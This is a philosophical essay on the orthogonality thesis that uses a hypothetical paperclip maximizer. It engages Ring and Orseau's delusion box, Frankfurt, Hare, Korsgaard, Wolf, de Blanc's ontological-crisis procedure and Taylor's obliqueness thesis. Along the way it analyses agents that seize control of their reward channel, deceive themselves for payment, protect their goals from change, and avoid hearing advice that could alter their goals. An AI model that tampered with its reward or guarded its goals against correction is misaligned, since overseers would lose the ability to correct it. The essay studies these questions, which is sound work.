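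Ring and Orseau call their reasons for these conclusions "arguments" rather than proofs, but the argument about reward is easy to check. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from not using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p, while not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), so the agent will use it once p is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, reports that Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

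Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent is inherently interested in its environment, and that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The other three agents use the box because their utilities depend entirely on what they observe. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal is a pattern of observations, not a state of the world. None of the four values a state of the world, such as there being more paperclips, independently of what it observes. The result therefore doesn't show that an intelligent agent has to value truth for its own sake.

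An agent of that sort will rank using the box below making paperclips if it foresees that the box would show it a full warehouse while the real one stayed empty. Bill Hibbard makes a similar proposal in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, where the agent calculates utility from its model of the environment instead of directly from its inputs. The agent then needs an accurate model. Hibbard does not regard this as a special weakness, because any agent with a bad model is in trouble, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

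It may still be difficult to build an agent whose goal concerns the world. Arbital notes that a computable version of AIXI can care only about functions of its sensory data, and that its architecture couldn't easily be changed to make it care about creating diamonds. According to the same article, Christiano doubts that some goals can stay stable because a system's internal retraining may be able to supervise only goals about sense data. If he is right, paperclip maximizers may be unstable for a reason unrelated to the value of paperclips.

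Even the reinforcement-learning agent still cares about truth, because it needs to falsify only the reward in its observations. When Ring and Orseau allow the environment to alter the agent's code, this agent behaves much like one whose only aim is to survive, because anything that damaged its code could end the stream of reward. It therefore needs accurate beliefs about threats. The prediction-seeking agent has more trouble learning about threats, since doing so means receiving observations it may fail to predict. So an agent can have a strong interest in deceiving itself about one thing and in being right about nearly everything else.

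### Whether the maximizer really cares about truth

An obvious objection is that none of this is caring about truth. The maximizer cares about paperclips, and its interest in truth disappears whenever an error would produce more of them. Suppose that its ore is type 2, and that an eccentric investor who can inspect its memory will give it 50 paperclips for sincerely believing the ore is type 1. If the maximizer believes the truth, it will run process B and make 60 paperclips. If it gives itself the false belief, it will run process A and make only 20, but the investor's 50 will bring its total to 70, so it has a reason to deceive itself.

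The maximizer also has no interest in truths it can't use. Suppose it is searching an archive for old steel prices and finds three independent records that a long-dead clerk had brown eyes. It would not have given up a single paperclip to learn this. But now that it has the evidence, believing the clerk's eyes were blue would be a mistake, even if the mistake had no effect on how many paperclips it made.

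The philosopher Thomas Kelly developed a general objection of this kind in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique* (2003). By "epistemic rationality" he meant, roughly, believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. Some philosophers regard this as a form of instrumental rationality, in which well-supported beliefs are a means to having true ones. Kelly objected that people often lack the goal of having a true belief about a given subject, and that even then their evidence gives them reasons for belief. He later defended the paper against Adam Leite in a reply, which he lists in *Online Papers* as *Evidence and Normativity*.

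Kelly seems to be right about the clerk's eyes. The maximizer's reason for believing they were brown is the three records, which would be just as good a reason for an agent with any other goal. Good's theorem explains why the maximizer should look at evidence that might be useful, but it assumes that the maximizer will then update correctly, so it doesn't provide the reason for the belief either.

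Extending the proof partly fills this gap. Before the agent looks, its best plan is to respond to each result with the act that has the highest expected utility given that result. An agent that updates by conditionalization will carry out this plan, but one that updates another way may not. A maximizer therefore has an instrumental reason to be built to update correctly. But this reason applies only to beliefs that might affect what it does, and only if nobody rewards it for holding them, so it doesn't cover the clerk's eyes or the investor's offer.

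It is less clear that Kelly's argument helps critics of the orthogonality thesis. If evidence gives an agent reason to believe something whatever its goals are, the agent can respond to that reason without having truth as a goal. A paperclip maximizer might be built to update on all the evidence it notices, and would then believe that the clerk's eyes were brown even though it wants only paperclips. Kelly's argument shows that the standards for belief don't come from the goal of making paperclips. The conclusion that rational believers must want truth for its own sake requires the further premise that nobody can follow those standards without wanting to, and a system that updates automatically is a counterexample to that premise.

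Haugeland would probably have said that such a system doesn't mind being wrong. The maximizer does mind in one sense when its beliefs affect its output, since errors then lead it to change its plans and use resources on checking. It may correct other errors with nothing at stake for it. If the first premise requires every error to matter to the agent for its own sake, the maximizer doesn't meet that requirement. A defender of the premise then has to explain why failing to meet it would make the maximizer worse at prediction or planning.

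### Accuracy as a policy

Part of the objection depends on judging beliefs one at a time. An agent with limited time and memory can't work out how useful each of its beliefs will be, and may do better with a general habit of accuracy. Some defenders of the instrumental view of epistemic rationality similarly evaluate the benefits of rules for forming beliefs rather than the benefits of each belief.

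The investor's offer shows how useful such a habit could be. If the maximizer makes itself believe that its ore is type 1, it will probably also conclude that the mine supplies type 1 ore. When a second load of type 2 arrives from the same mine, it will run process A again and make 20 paperclips instead of 60. Over the two loads it will have 90 paperclips, including the investor's 50, whereas an honest maximizer would have made 120. The self-deceived maximizer would also have trouble discovering its mistake, because it has erased the belief that led it to expect a loss.

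A habit of accuracy can also lead the maximizer to investigate things with no obvious use. Nobody can predict all the results of new research, so an agent that followed up only anomalies with a foreseeable use would miss some important ones. It might do better to set aside resources for investigating surprises in general, because some have been useful before. This would look much like curiosity to an outsider. The same policy could include giving up theories that keep failing, as Haugeland required of scientists.

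But a maximizer that adopts this policy for the sake of paperclips has no reason to follow it when it can identify a safe exception that yields more of them. A more sophisticated maximizer might accept the false belief, collect the investor's 50 paperclips, and set a timer to restore the true belief before it processed the ore. It would end up with 110 paperclips and no lasting error. The better an agent can predict the effects of its mistakes and undo them, the weaker the argument for a strict habit. The argument is therefore strongest for limited agents, and an ideal maximizer of the kind Good described wouldn't need the habit.

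### What difference remains in conduct

An agent that values truth for its own sake would sometimes behave just as the maximizer does. Suppose an agent wants both true beliefs and paperclips and is willing to trade one for the other. Accepting the simple version of the investor's offer would bring it 10 more paperclips than honesty would, so it would refuse if it valued a true belief about the ore at more than 10 paperclips and accept if it valued it at less. If the investor offered enough, it would deceive itself. Only an agent that would not trade truth for anything would refuse every offer, and it might plan poorly in a world where other people could exploit its refusal.

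The two agents also differ in which questions they will spend resources on. The maximizer will study abstract mathematics or the history of a distant galaxy only if it expects the work, or a general policy of doing such work, to help it make paperclips. This difference might be hard to see for a long time, since a growing industrial project can use a great deal of science. It would become obvious as the maximizer ran out of decisions to make and further knowledge lost its value. The maximizer would then have reason to melt down its telescopes and the archives it no longer needed, while an agent that valued truth for its own sake would have a reason to keep them.

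Neither difference prevents the maximizer from being extremely good at finding out how the world works while the knowledge is useful. But an instrumental interest in truth gives it almost no reason to investigate whether paperclips are worth wanting. In Good's theorem, evidence changes the agent's probabilities but not its utilities. Suppose an infallible adviser offers to tell the maximizer, for free, whether paperclips are worth wanting. The answer may help it predict what philosophers will do, but is otherwise useless to it, because the same acts will lead to the most paperclips either way. If the maximizer suspects that hearing the answer would change what it wants, it can no longer assume, as the theorem requires, that it will go on maximizing paperclips afterwards, and it has a reason not to listen.

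## Full commitment to an arbitrary goal

People devoted to a cause usually believe it deserves their devotion, and most would be troubled to learn that it didn't. A paperclip maximizer that won't listen to advice about whether paperclips are worth wanting can therefore seem more like a compulsive hand-washer than a committed agent. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that the maximizer could be as committed to paperclips as anyone has ever been to anything, whether or not paperclips deserve it.

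The best support for this reply comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about people in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005). He agrees that people want to get things right, including what they care about. But he thinks there is much less to get right about this than most philosophers suppose.

### Frankfurt on caring

Frankfurt starts from the human ability to reflect on a desire and respond to it. A person may notice that she is envious and wish she weren't, or notice that she feels generous and be glad of it. Philosophers call desires about one's own desires "higher-order". Frankfurt thinks small children and nonhuman animals lack these desires and follow whichever impulse is strongest.

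Someone who notices a desire can accept it as her own, which Frankfurt calls identifying with it, or reject it as alien. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes over him from nowhere. The desire is real, and firing his pistol would satisfy it, but it horrifies him. He concludes that he has no reason at all to fire, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh, because a desire gives a person reasons only if she identifies with it. She can do so out of weary resignation, without enthusiasm or much thought, and people accept most of their desires by default.

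Caring about something takes more than wanting it. A person may want to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the desire vanished before she did it. If she cared about flicking the crumb, she would also want to keep wanting to. She would consider it a lapse to neglect the desire, and would try to revive it if it faded.

A person is wholehearted if she wants something, wants to want it, and has no conflicting desire at any level. Some wholehearted people also can't bring themselves to stop caring and don't wish they could. Frankfurt calls this constraint volitional necessity, and he calls caring of this kind love. An addict may also be unable to stop, but his craving forces him against his will, whereas a mother who can't bring herself to abandon her child is doing what she wants.

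A person can be fully committed to something that isn't worth caring about. Frankfurt says that children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from noticing how exceptional the children are. In his view, love creates reasons but isn't a conclusion from them. Someone who loves a person takes the fact that an action would help that person as a reason to do it. Frankfurt says much the same about staying alive. He thinks people look for worthwhile projects because they already intend to go on living and would rather not be bored, and he rejects the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that people's projects give them a reason to go on living.

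Frankfurt also argues that nothing is important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences don't count. But to know whether that difference is important, we would have to know whether it makes a further important difference, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks that only what people actually care about can stop the regress. Anyone who wants to know what she *should* care about therefore has to start from what she *does* care about.

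This argument is weaker than Frankfurt's description of caring. It shows that explanations of importance have to stop somewhere, but not that they have to stop at caring. Someone who thinks agony matters in itself can stop there, and Frankfurt would need a separate argument that this is a worse place to stop. But his account of what commitment is like doesn't depend on the regress. Even if some things are important in themselves, parents can love their children without first checking whether their children are.

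### Whether the maximizer meets Frankfurt's conditions

Frankfurt distinguishes intelligence from rationality. He says an insect that keeps dodging a person's swats behaves intelligently, although it can't reflect on what it wants. A crude paperclip machine might likewise be very effective but have no attitude toward its own desires, in which case it wouldn't care about paperclips in Frankfurt's sense.

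A maximizer that plans years ahead, by contrast, has a reason to want to keep wanting paperclips, namely Bostrom's goal-content integrity. This closely resembles Frankfurt's account of caring. The maximizer would treat any weakening of its desire for paperclips as a fault and try to repair it.

Unlike Frankfurt's wholehearted lover, the maximizer wants to keep its desire only as a means. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips, and a trustworthy rival offers to make two million if the maximizer rewrites itself to want staples. The maximizer will accept. Frankfurt says that a wholehearted lover can't bring himself to take steps that would end his love, so the maximizer seems to fail this condition. But suppose a mother could save her son's life only by taking a drug that would end her love for him. Many mothers would take it, and it would be strange to conclude that they loved their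 sons less than mothers who refused. Frankfurt's condition is too strict if it excludes these mothers. If it allows them because they take the drug out of love and not from any reservation about it, it also allows the maximizer.

Critics might also doubt that the maximizer identifies with its desire. Frankfurt says that a person who has a desire faces the question of whether to accept it. The maximizer's acceptance may look empty, because it has no other final goal that could give it grounds for refusing. But Frankfurt can't easily press this objection, because his lovers can't help accepting their love either. He also wouldn't object that engineers had installed the goal. He holds that a person's present attitude to a desire matters, not how she came to have it, and that even blind chance could produce a will that was harmonious and free.

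The maximizer can easily be wholehearted because it has a single final goal. Frankfurt admits that real people are so ambivalent that often we can say only that part of them loves something and part of them doesn't. He stipulates that lovers have no conflicts to keep his discussion simple, and the maximizer fits that stipulation better than any human being.

Volitional necessity fits the maximizer less well. Unless someone makes it an offer like the rival's, the maximizer can't bring itself to change its goal, even if it has the technical skill to do so. But Frankfurt's rational person also finds many particular acts unthinkable and would not even consider them, whereas an expected-utility maximizer weighs every possible act. It would melt down ten thousand paperclips if this let it make ten thousand and one from the metal.

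Frankfurt says that a lover will accept no substitute for what he loves, so the maximizer doesn't love any individual paperclip. It might still love the project of maximizing the number of paperclips. Frankfurt allows that people can love a tradition or a "nonmoral ideal", and says that love is a matter of the will and doesn't require any particular feeling. Even if devotion to such a project doesn't count as love, it can count as caring, because a person can care about replaceable things.

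### The limits that Frankfurt sets

Frankfurt doesn't think people can care about just anything. David Hume remarked that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but says that anyone who had it would be a lunatic. He calls such a person "volitionally irrational", meaning that the defect is in the will and not in the intellect. A machine that destroyed the world to make paperclips would presumably have the same defect.

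The limits come from human nature, though. According to Frankfurt, people can't help caring about staying alive, about avoiding injury, misery and endless boredom, and about having some contact with others, and he thinks morality elaborates on these concerns. Someone who loved death or misery for its own sake would be unintelligible to us. But Frankfurt says this person would not have overlooked or miscalculated anything, and that his will is "deformed" rather than in error. He may reason as well as anyone else. The paperclip maximizer could similarly be insane by human standards without being wrong about anything. Its will would have different limits, and it might, for example, be unable to bring itself to stop at a billion paperclips.

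Frankfurt thinks our cares can go wrong in several ways: two things we love may conflict, something we love may not be what we took it for, or we may not love it as much as we thought. Once we have learned all we can about these, he says, "There is nothing else to get right." A paperclip maximizer could investigate all of them. It might discover, for example, that it had been counting staples as paperclips, and correct its records. After getting right everything Frankfurt thinks there is to get right about caring, it would still want paperclips.

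Piller (2008), in *Morality's Place*, finds a similar view in the nineteenth-century philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. According to Piller, both Kierkegaard and Frankfurt regard endorsing one's way of life as an exercise of will, not reason. This matters for the orthogonality thesis because we might expect a more intelligent agent to be better at endorsing goals if endorsement were an exercise of reason, but not if it is an exercise of will.

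Frankfurt accepts that when people care about different things, some of their conflicts have no rational solution, and they may have to separate or "slug it out". On his view, a human might have no argument that would change a paperclip maximizer's mind, even though neither was making a mistake.

### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare had described a similarly committed person in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement has to accept it in every similar case, including those in which he would be the victim. A creditor who says that he ought to send his debtor to prison must agree that his own creditors ought to send him there if he can't pay them. Most people who think this through withdraw the judgement, because they don't want to go to prison.

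Hare recognized that this argument doesn't work on someone he called the fanatic. He imagined using forged evidence to persuade a Nazi that he and his wife were both of Jewish descent. Nearly all Nazis would then abandon their principles, but the fanatic would tell the authorities to take him and his family to a concentration camp. Hare could find no contradiction in the fanatic's position, but took comfort in the thought that such people are very rare.

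The fanatic shows that someone can apply a terrible ideal with perfect consistency, even to himself. Hare's test sets people's ideals against other things they want, such as their freedom or the lives of their families, and the fanatic passes it only by sacrificing all of these. The maximizer could pass far more easily because it has no other final goals to sacrifice. If it were no longer useful for making paperclips and its casing contained enough steel for 5,000 of them, it would want somebody to melt it down.

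Hare later argued, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), that nobody can fully know what another person's suffering is like without acquiring an equally strong desire not to suffer that way if he were in that person's place. A well-informed fanatic would then have to weigh all his victims' desires against his own, and his ideal could prevail only if his desire for it was stronger than all of theirs combined. If Hare was right, accurate knowledge of other minds would make many final goals harder to keep.

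A defender of the maximizer can reject Hare's claim about what knowledge requires. A chess player has to know that her opponent wants to capture her queen, and perhaps how badly he wants to, but she doesn't need to want it herself. The maximizer could represent a person's terror in as much detail as it needed to predict what the person would do, and use the prediction to make paperclips. Hare might say that it didn't *fully* know what terror was like, but it would still know enough to plan. And even if it did acquire the desire not to be terrified in that person's place, Hare's argument requires it to give that desire weight in a moral judgement, which the maximizer, unlike the fanatic, doesn't have to make.

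### The authentic Nazi

Martin Heidegger's critics raise a related problem about his idea of authenticity. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger wrote that people mostly live as "one" lives, doing and thinking what everybody else does. Anxiety and the prospect of death can show a person that nobody else can live her life for her. If she faces this and takes responsibility for how she lives, she is resolute, and her life is authentically her own. Heidegger didn't say what she should resolve to do, and held that only the resolution itself could determine that. Karl Löwith, one of his former students, later recalled a joke among the students about someone who was thoroughly resolved but didn't know what he was resolved to do.

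Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and critics have asked whether anything in his account of authenticity counted against that decision. A Nazi could face his own death, stop following the crowd and take full responsibility for his choice, and so would seem to be authentic. Critics use this example to argue that authenticity is not enough for a good life. It also shows that a person can be completely serious about any aim and take full responsibility for it.

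The problem matters for the case against orthogonality because Haugeland took his idea of existential commitment from his reading of Heidegger. Heidegger wrote that a resolute person holds herself free to take her resolution back, and Haugeland emphasized this. It gives him a partial answer to the critics, because on his reading an authentic Nazi would have to be prepared to abandon Nazism if it kept failing.

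How much this rules out depends on what would count as failure. Nazi doctrine included many false claims about biology and history, and a Nazi who took responsibility for them as a scientist does for a theory would have had to give them up, along with his politics if it depended on them. But someone who just wanted his own nation to dominate all others could drop the false biology and keep the aim. The maximizer's goal is even less vulnerable to this kind of correction, because it doesn't depend on any theory about why paperclips deserve to exist.

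### Korsgaard on the logic of caring

Christine Korsgaard (2006), in *Morality and the Logic of Caring*, replied to Frankfurt that caring about anything may commit a person to more than she realizes. Debra Satz, who edited Frankfurt's lectures, summarizes the reply in her preface, printed in German in his *Sich selbst ernst nehmen* (2007). According to Satz, Korsgaard holds that morality gives reasons even to people who think it unimportant. She also holds that caring has a logic that extends beyond the particular things a person cares about, and that anyone who cares about something may already be committed to values that everyone shares.

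*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes two of her best-known arguments as starting from something that all agents unavoidably do. An argument of this kind would be a serious threat to the maximizer. It can avoid caring about morality, but it can't avoid caring about something, since it cares about paperclips. Korsgaard's other writings suggest how the steps might go:

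1. An agent that cares about something treats it as a source of reasons.
2. These reasons have to hold from one time to another. If a woman decides today to write a book, her decision has to count for something tomorrow, or she will never write it.
3. A reason is therefore something that different points of view can share, such as hers today and hers tomorrow.
4. Nothing in the idea of a reason limits the sharing to the points of view of one person, so other people's reasons must count for her too.
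5. To let other people's reasons count in this way is to accept the basis of morality.

A defender of the maximizer can dispute the third step. Suppose the maximizer orders wire on Monday and starts bending it on Tuesday. It bends the wire because that is still the best way to make paperclips, not out of respect for Monday's decision. If a better way had turned up overnight, it would have left the wire unused. Its plans stay consistent over time because it wants the same thing every day, and this doesn't require reasons to pass from one point of view to another.

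The fourth step is also open to challenge. The paperclip maximizer can agree that anyone who cares about something has a reason to pursue it, and so that a staple maximizer has a reason to make staples. It doesn't follow that the paperclip maximizer has any reason to help, just as a chess player can accept that her opponent has good reason to try to win without having a reason to help him. Korsgaard needs the staple maximizer's reasons to be reasons for the paperclip maximizer too, and the paperclip maximizer's ability to carry out long plans doesn't show that they are.

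Korsgaard takes another argument from Kant. She argues that when we treat our own ends as worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves, and that we can't consistently value ourselves in this way without valuing other people. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* discusses the underlying idea that deliberating and choosing are themselves valuable. The maximizer seems to be a counterexample. It doesn't think its choice is what makes paperclips matter, and the melted casing shows that it values itself only as equipment.

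Frankfurt would also object to the idea of a self that is separate from its cares and gives them value, because he thinks what we love makes us who we are. A review of the volume of lectures and commentaries, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2010), similarly argues that Korsgaard misunderstands his view of how the self relates to the will.

The defender has to show that one of Korsgaard's steps is unsound, and the third and fourth both look vulnerable. The defender should not reply that even if caring about getting things right did commit the maximizer to morality, the maximizer could ignore that commitment. Critics say that caring about getting things right includes caring about coherence, and if Korsgaard's steps were sound, an agent that accepted the first and rejected the last would be incoherent. The defender would then be giving up half of the paperclip reply, that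 the maximizer cares about getting things right, to save the other half, that it is fully committed to its goal.

### Wolf on worthy objects

Susan Wolf's objection to Frankfurt, in "The True, the Good, and the Lovable" (2002), concerns the things people love. In its subtitle, she accuses him of avoiding objectivity. Her later view, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), shares a good deal with his. She agrees that love gives people reasons that come neither from self-interest nor from morality. When she stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume, she isn't doing it for her own benefit or out of duty. Similarly, she struggles with an article because she wants the argument to be sound and the writing clear, and she neither knows nor cares whether the extra effort is good for her.

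Wolf thinks love can go wrong in two ways. People may misjudge what is good for the thing they love, as when they overwater a plant. They may also love something that doesn't merit so much devotion. Her example is a teenager who signs over his trust fund to a cult. His own opinion of the cult doesn't settle whether it deserves the money. Wolf concludes that a life is meaningful only if the person loves things worthy of love and actively engages with them. On this view, someone who does crosswords all day isn't living a meaningful life, however much she loves doing them.

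A defender can accept all of this, because Wolf doesn't deny that the crossword enthusiast loves crosswords, only that this love gives her life meaning. Richard Taylor, in his book *Good and Evil* (1970), had imagined a case even closer to the maximizer's. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever. Taylor supposed that they also took pity on him and gave him an irrational desire to push stones. He thought this would be enough to make Sisyphus's life meaningful, and Wolf disagrees. But both assume that Sisyphus could have the desire and spend eternity acting on it.

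Wolf's account of motivation could be a stronger objection than her account of meaning. She says that people are motivated in such pursuits by a value they perceive or imagine outside themselves. If all caring involved believing in such a value, the maximizer would have to believe that paperclips were valuable. That belief might be false, and an agent that cared about truth would have to give it up if the evidence went against it. The agent might then lose its devotion to paperclips.

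The best reply to Wolf is Frankfurt's observation that some parents love children who they recognize have no particular merit. If he is right, people can love something without believing it has worth, and the maximizer can simply prefer more paperclips to fewer. Wolf may be describing how most people come to love philosophy or the cello, but that doesn't show that an agent that doesn't believe its goal has worth would be less devoted or work less hard.

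Her objection works better against agents that want what they love to be worthy of love. The teenager probably has this wish. If he came to see the cult as worthless, he might stop loving it, and if he didn't, he would be in conflict with himself. An arbitrary goal would be unstable in any agent with the same wish if the agent could find out what was worthy. Frankfurt's account doesn't require the wish, and being devoted to paperclips wouldn't give it to the maximizer.

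### Devotion and openness to correction

How strongly an agent is committed to an end is separate from whether it would give up that end on finding that it was mistaken. A man may be only mildly fond of collecting bottle tops, yet be unwilling to consider whether the hobby is worth his time. A bullfighter may risk his life for his art every Sunday for twenty years, then retire because somebody has convinced him that it is cruel. He may have been just as devoted during those years as a colleague who would never have listened.

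Frankfurt defines a wholehearted person as one who has no reservations, and such a person can still be open to correction. A woman who is sure that her keys are in her bag walks to her front door without a second thought, but she would change her mind if she found the bag empty. The bullfighter could have been wholehearted in the same way, with no doubts about his art until he heard an argument that persuaded him.

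The paperclip reply is right that an agent can stay wholeheartedly committed to an end that nobody else sees the point of, without ever asking whether it is worth pursuing. The arguments of Korsgaard and Wolf don't show otherwise. But two maximizers could be equally devoted to paperclips even if one would ignore any discovery that paperclips were not worth wanting and the other would respond by giving them up. A critic of the orthogonality thesis claims that an agent that cares about getting things right must be like the second machine. That claim still needs an argument, but the first machine's dedication doesn't refute it, because the second would work just as hard for paperclips until it changed its mind.

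## Goals that lose their meaning when beliefs change

An agent can lose a final goal without deciding that the goal wasn't worth wanting. Suppose a monk wants above all to serve God and then becomes convinced that there is no God. He may think as highly of serving God as before, but he now believes there is nobody to serve. If learning the truth could undo the goal of making paperclips in a similar way, a critic could challenge the orthogonality thesis without showing that some things are really worth wanting. The paperclip maximizer's indifference to advice about what is worth wanting wouldn't protect its goal either.

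### Goals with false presuppositions

The monk's goal has a presupposition, a belief that has to be true for the goal to apply to anything. Many goals about things that don't exist have no such presupposition. In the comments on Richard Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis gives the example of a child who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. The child wants cake as much as before, and can bake one himself. The monk can't do the same, because a god he created wouldn't be the one he meant to serve. The paperclip maximizer is like the child. Its goal doesn't presuppose that any paperclips already exist, and if it found none, it would make the first one.

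What the monk does next depends on why he wanted to serve God. If he saw it as the way to help other people, it was an instrumental goal, and he can look for another way. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses a less clear-cut case, a person who believed that goodness simply was whatever God wanted. After losing his faith, he might despair, obey the nearest thing to a god he can find, or return to the moral feelings he had before he adopted the theory and attach them to things that exist. According to the article, each response is consistent, but most people would probably find the last most appealing, because only the theory rested on a factual mistake.

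A change in beliefs could leave some agents with no goal to return to. Another commenter on Ngo's essay imagines a robot that values only pleasure, and then learns that no being in its universe, itself included, has ever felt anything or ever could. Ruthenis accepts that the universe would be worthless to such a robot. Its utility function would still work, but it would assign the same number to every outcome, so the robot would have no reason to choose one act over another.

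This result requires complete certainty, though. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 10 to serving a God who exists and 0 to everything else. If it gives God's existence a probability of p, serving has an expected utility of 10p and every alternative has an expected utility of 0. The machine will therefore keep serving even if p falls from 0.999 to 0.001. A human monk usually has other goals as well. If leaving the monastery would bring him something worth 1 whether or not God exists, he should leave once p falls below 0.1. So evidence undermines a goal more easily when the agent also wants other things. An expected-utility maximizer with a single final goal would pursue even the slimmest chance of achieving it, perhaps by devoting itself to the search for God.

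### Changes in the basic picture

An agent goes through an ontological crisis when its ontology, its account of what sorts of things exist, changes. The reference article *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai argues in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) that it is a mild case at most, because a world of people and ordinary objects is much the same with or without gods.

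Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its utility function assigns numbers to arrangements of them. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The coins are still on the floor, but the utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. The new model supplies only particles, so the robot crashes.

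Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a similar example. An agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent could avoid the problem if its utility depended only on its own observations, since these keep the same form whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders want it to change the world, and observations are only a proxy for that.

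### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc works with simple models with a finite number of states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of going from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's utility function U is defined on the states of its old model, but the agent now believes a new model with different states.

His procedure looks for a function φ that matches each new state with an old one, or with several old states and a probability for each. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states matched with it, weighted by those probabilities. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U ∘ φ.

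De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone calls their states. If the models are almost the same, φ should match their states almost one to one. He therefore adds a second function in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, the agent translates it into the old model, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive when they differ. In a form that fits this description, the procedure minimizes

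Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where x ranges over the agent's actions, D is the divergence, and the subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the old and new models.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten computer searches, each starting from random values, follows.

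| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent will walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But translating between the two models introduces errors. In the longer corridor, one step right from the middle square leads to square 4. If the agent translates the middle square into the old model, takes the step there and translates back, it gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of about 0.5, although the right end is two steps away. No choice of φ and φ⁻¹ could remove every such error, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

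### Choices that the old goal doesn't settle

In the old corridor, the square at the right end was also the square three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, these are different squares. De Blanc concedes that the agent might, "stretching plausibility a bit", stop one step short of the right end. The old utility function doesn't determine which square the agent should aim for, because it only assigned 1 to a particular square, and both descriptions were true of that square.

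The choice is harder if the agent wanted to stand on old square 3, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, square 3 is two steps from the left end, but square 4 is the one that is one step from the right end. De Blanc's φ would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of about 0.5, although no square in the old corridor was worth half as much as another. This is a reasonable compromise, but the agent's original goal doesn't require it.

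De Blanc could also have given more weight to matching observations than to matching movements, or measured the mismatches in another way. His searches ended at several different solutions that no small change would improve. None of these choices follows from the facts about the corridor or from the wish to stand on a particular square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hopes that others will find better methods.

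Ordinary concepts raise the same problem. Arbital gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They can keep valuing warmth, since warm things are still warm. But if they had also valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both after learning that the two have little in common.

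They couldn't make the decision from a commitment to coherence alone. Arbital notes that an agent that no longer cares about warmth is consistent and content to stay that way, and so is an agent that values the particle motion. The article recommends keeping the value by default, but supports this by appealing to the intuitions of people who haven't made up their minds. The philosopher Steve Petersen gives coherence a larger role in filling such gaps in a goal. In these examples, though, an agent could know all the relevant facts, never contradict itself, and still have more than one way to continue.

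### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the "diagonality thesis", on which final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent, but they don't all end up with the same ones. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

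Taylor argues that intelligence and values are correlated because a utility function is most naturally stated in terms of some ontology (a set of concepts for describing the world), and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. When an agent's ontology changes, she knows of no satisfactory way to translate its old values into the new one, and she doubts that there is one. She thinks paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and become "more ontologically unnatural" to minds well above it.

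Another argument is that a difference in values can offset a difference in beliefs. Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks its ore is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Process A would make 100 paperclips from type 1 and 30 from type 2, and process B would make 60 from either. Its expected utility is 65 for A and 60 for B, so it chooses A. A second agent thinks type 1 is twice as likely as type 2, but values a paperclip made from type 1 ore half as much as one made from type 2. For this agent, A is worth ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 30 ≈ 43 and B is worth ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 60 = 40, so it also chooses A. The two agents would rank any other processes in the same order, and if they agree about how reliable ore tests are, they would still do so after seeing any test result. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, it would be odd if values did not.

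Taylor herself considers this argument relatively weak. It shows that an observer can't always distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values by watching how it behaves. But a program could still store the two in separate files and change only one.

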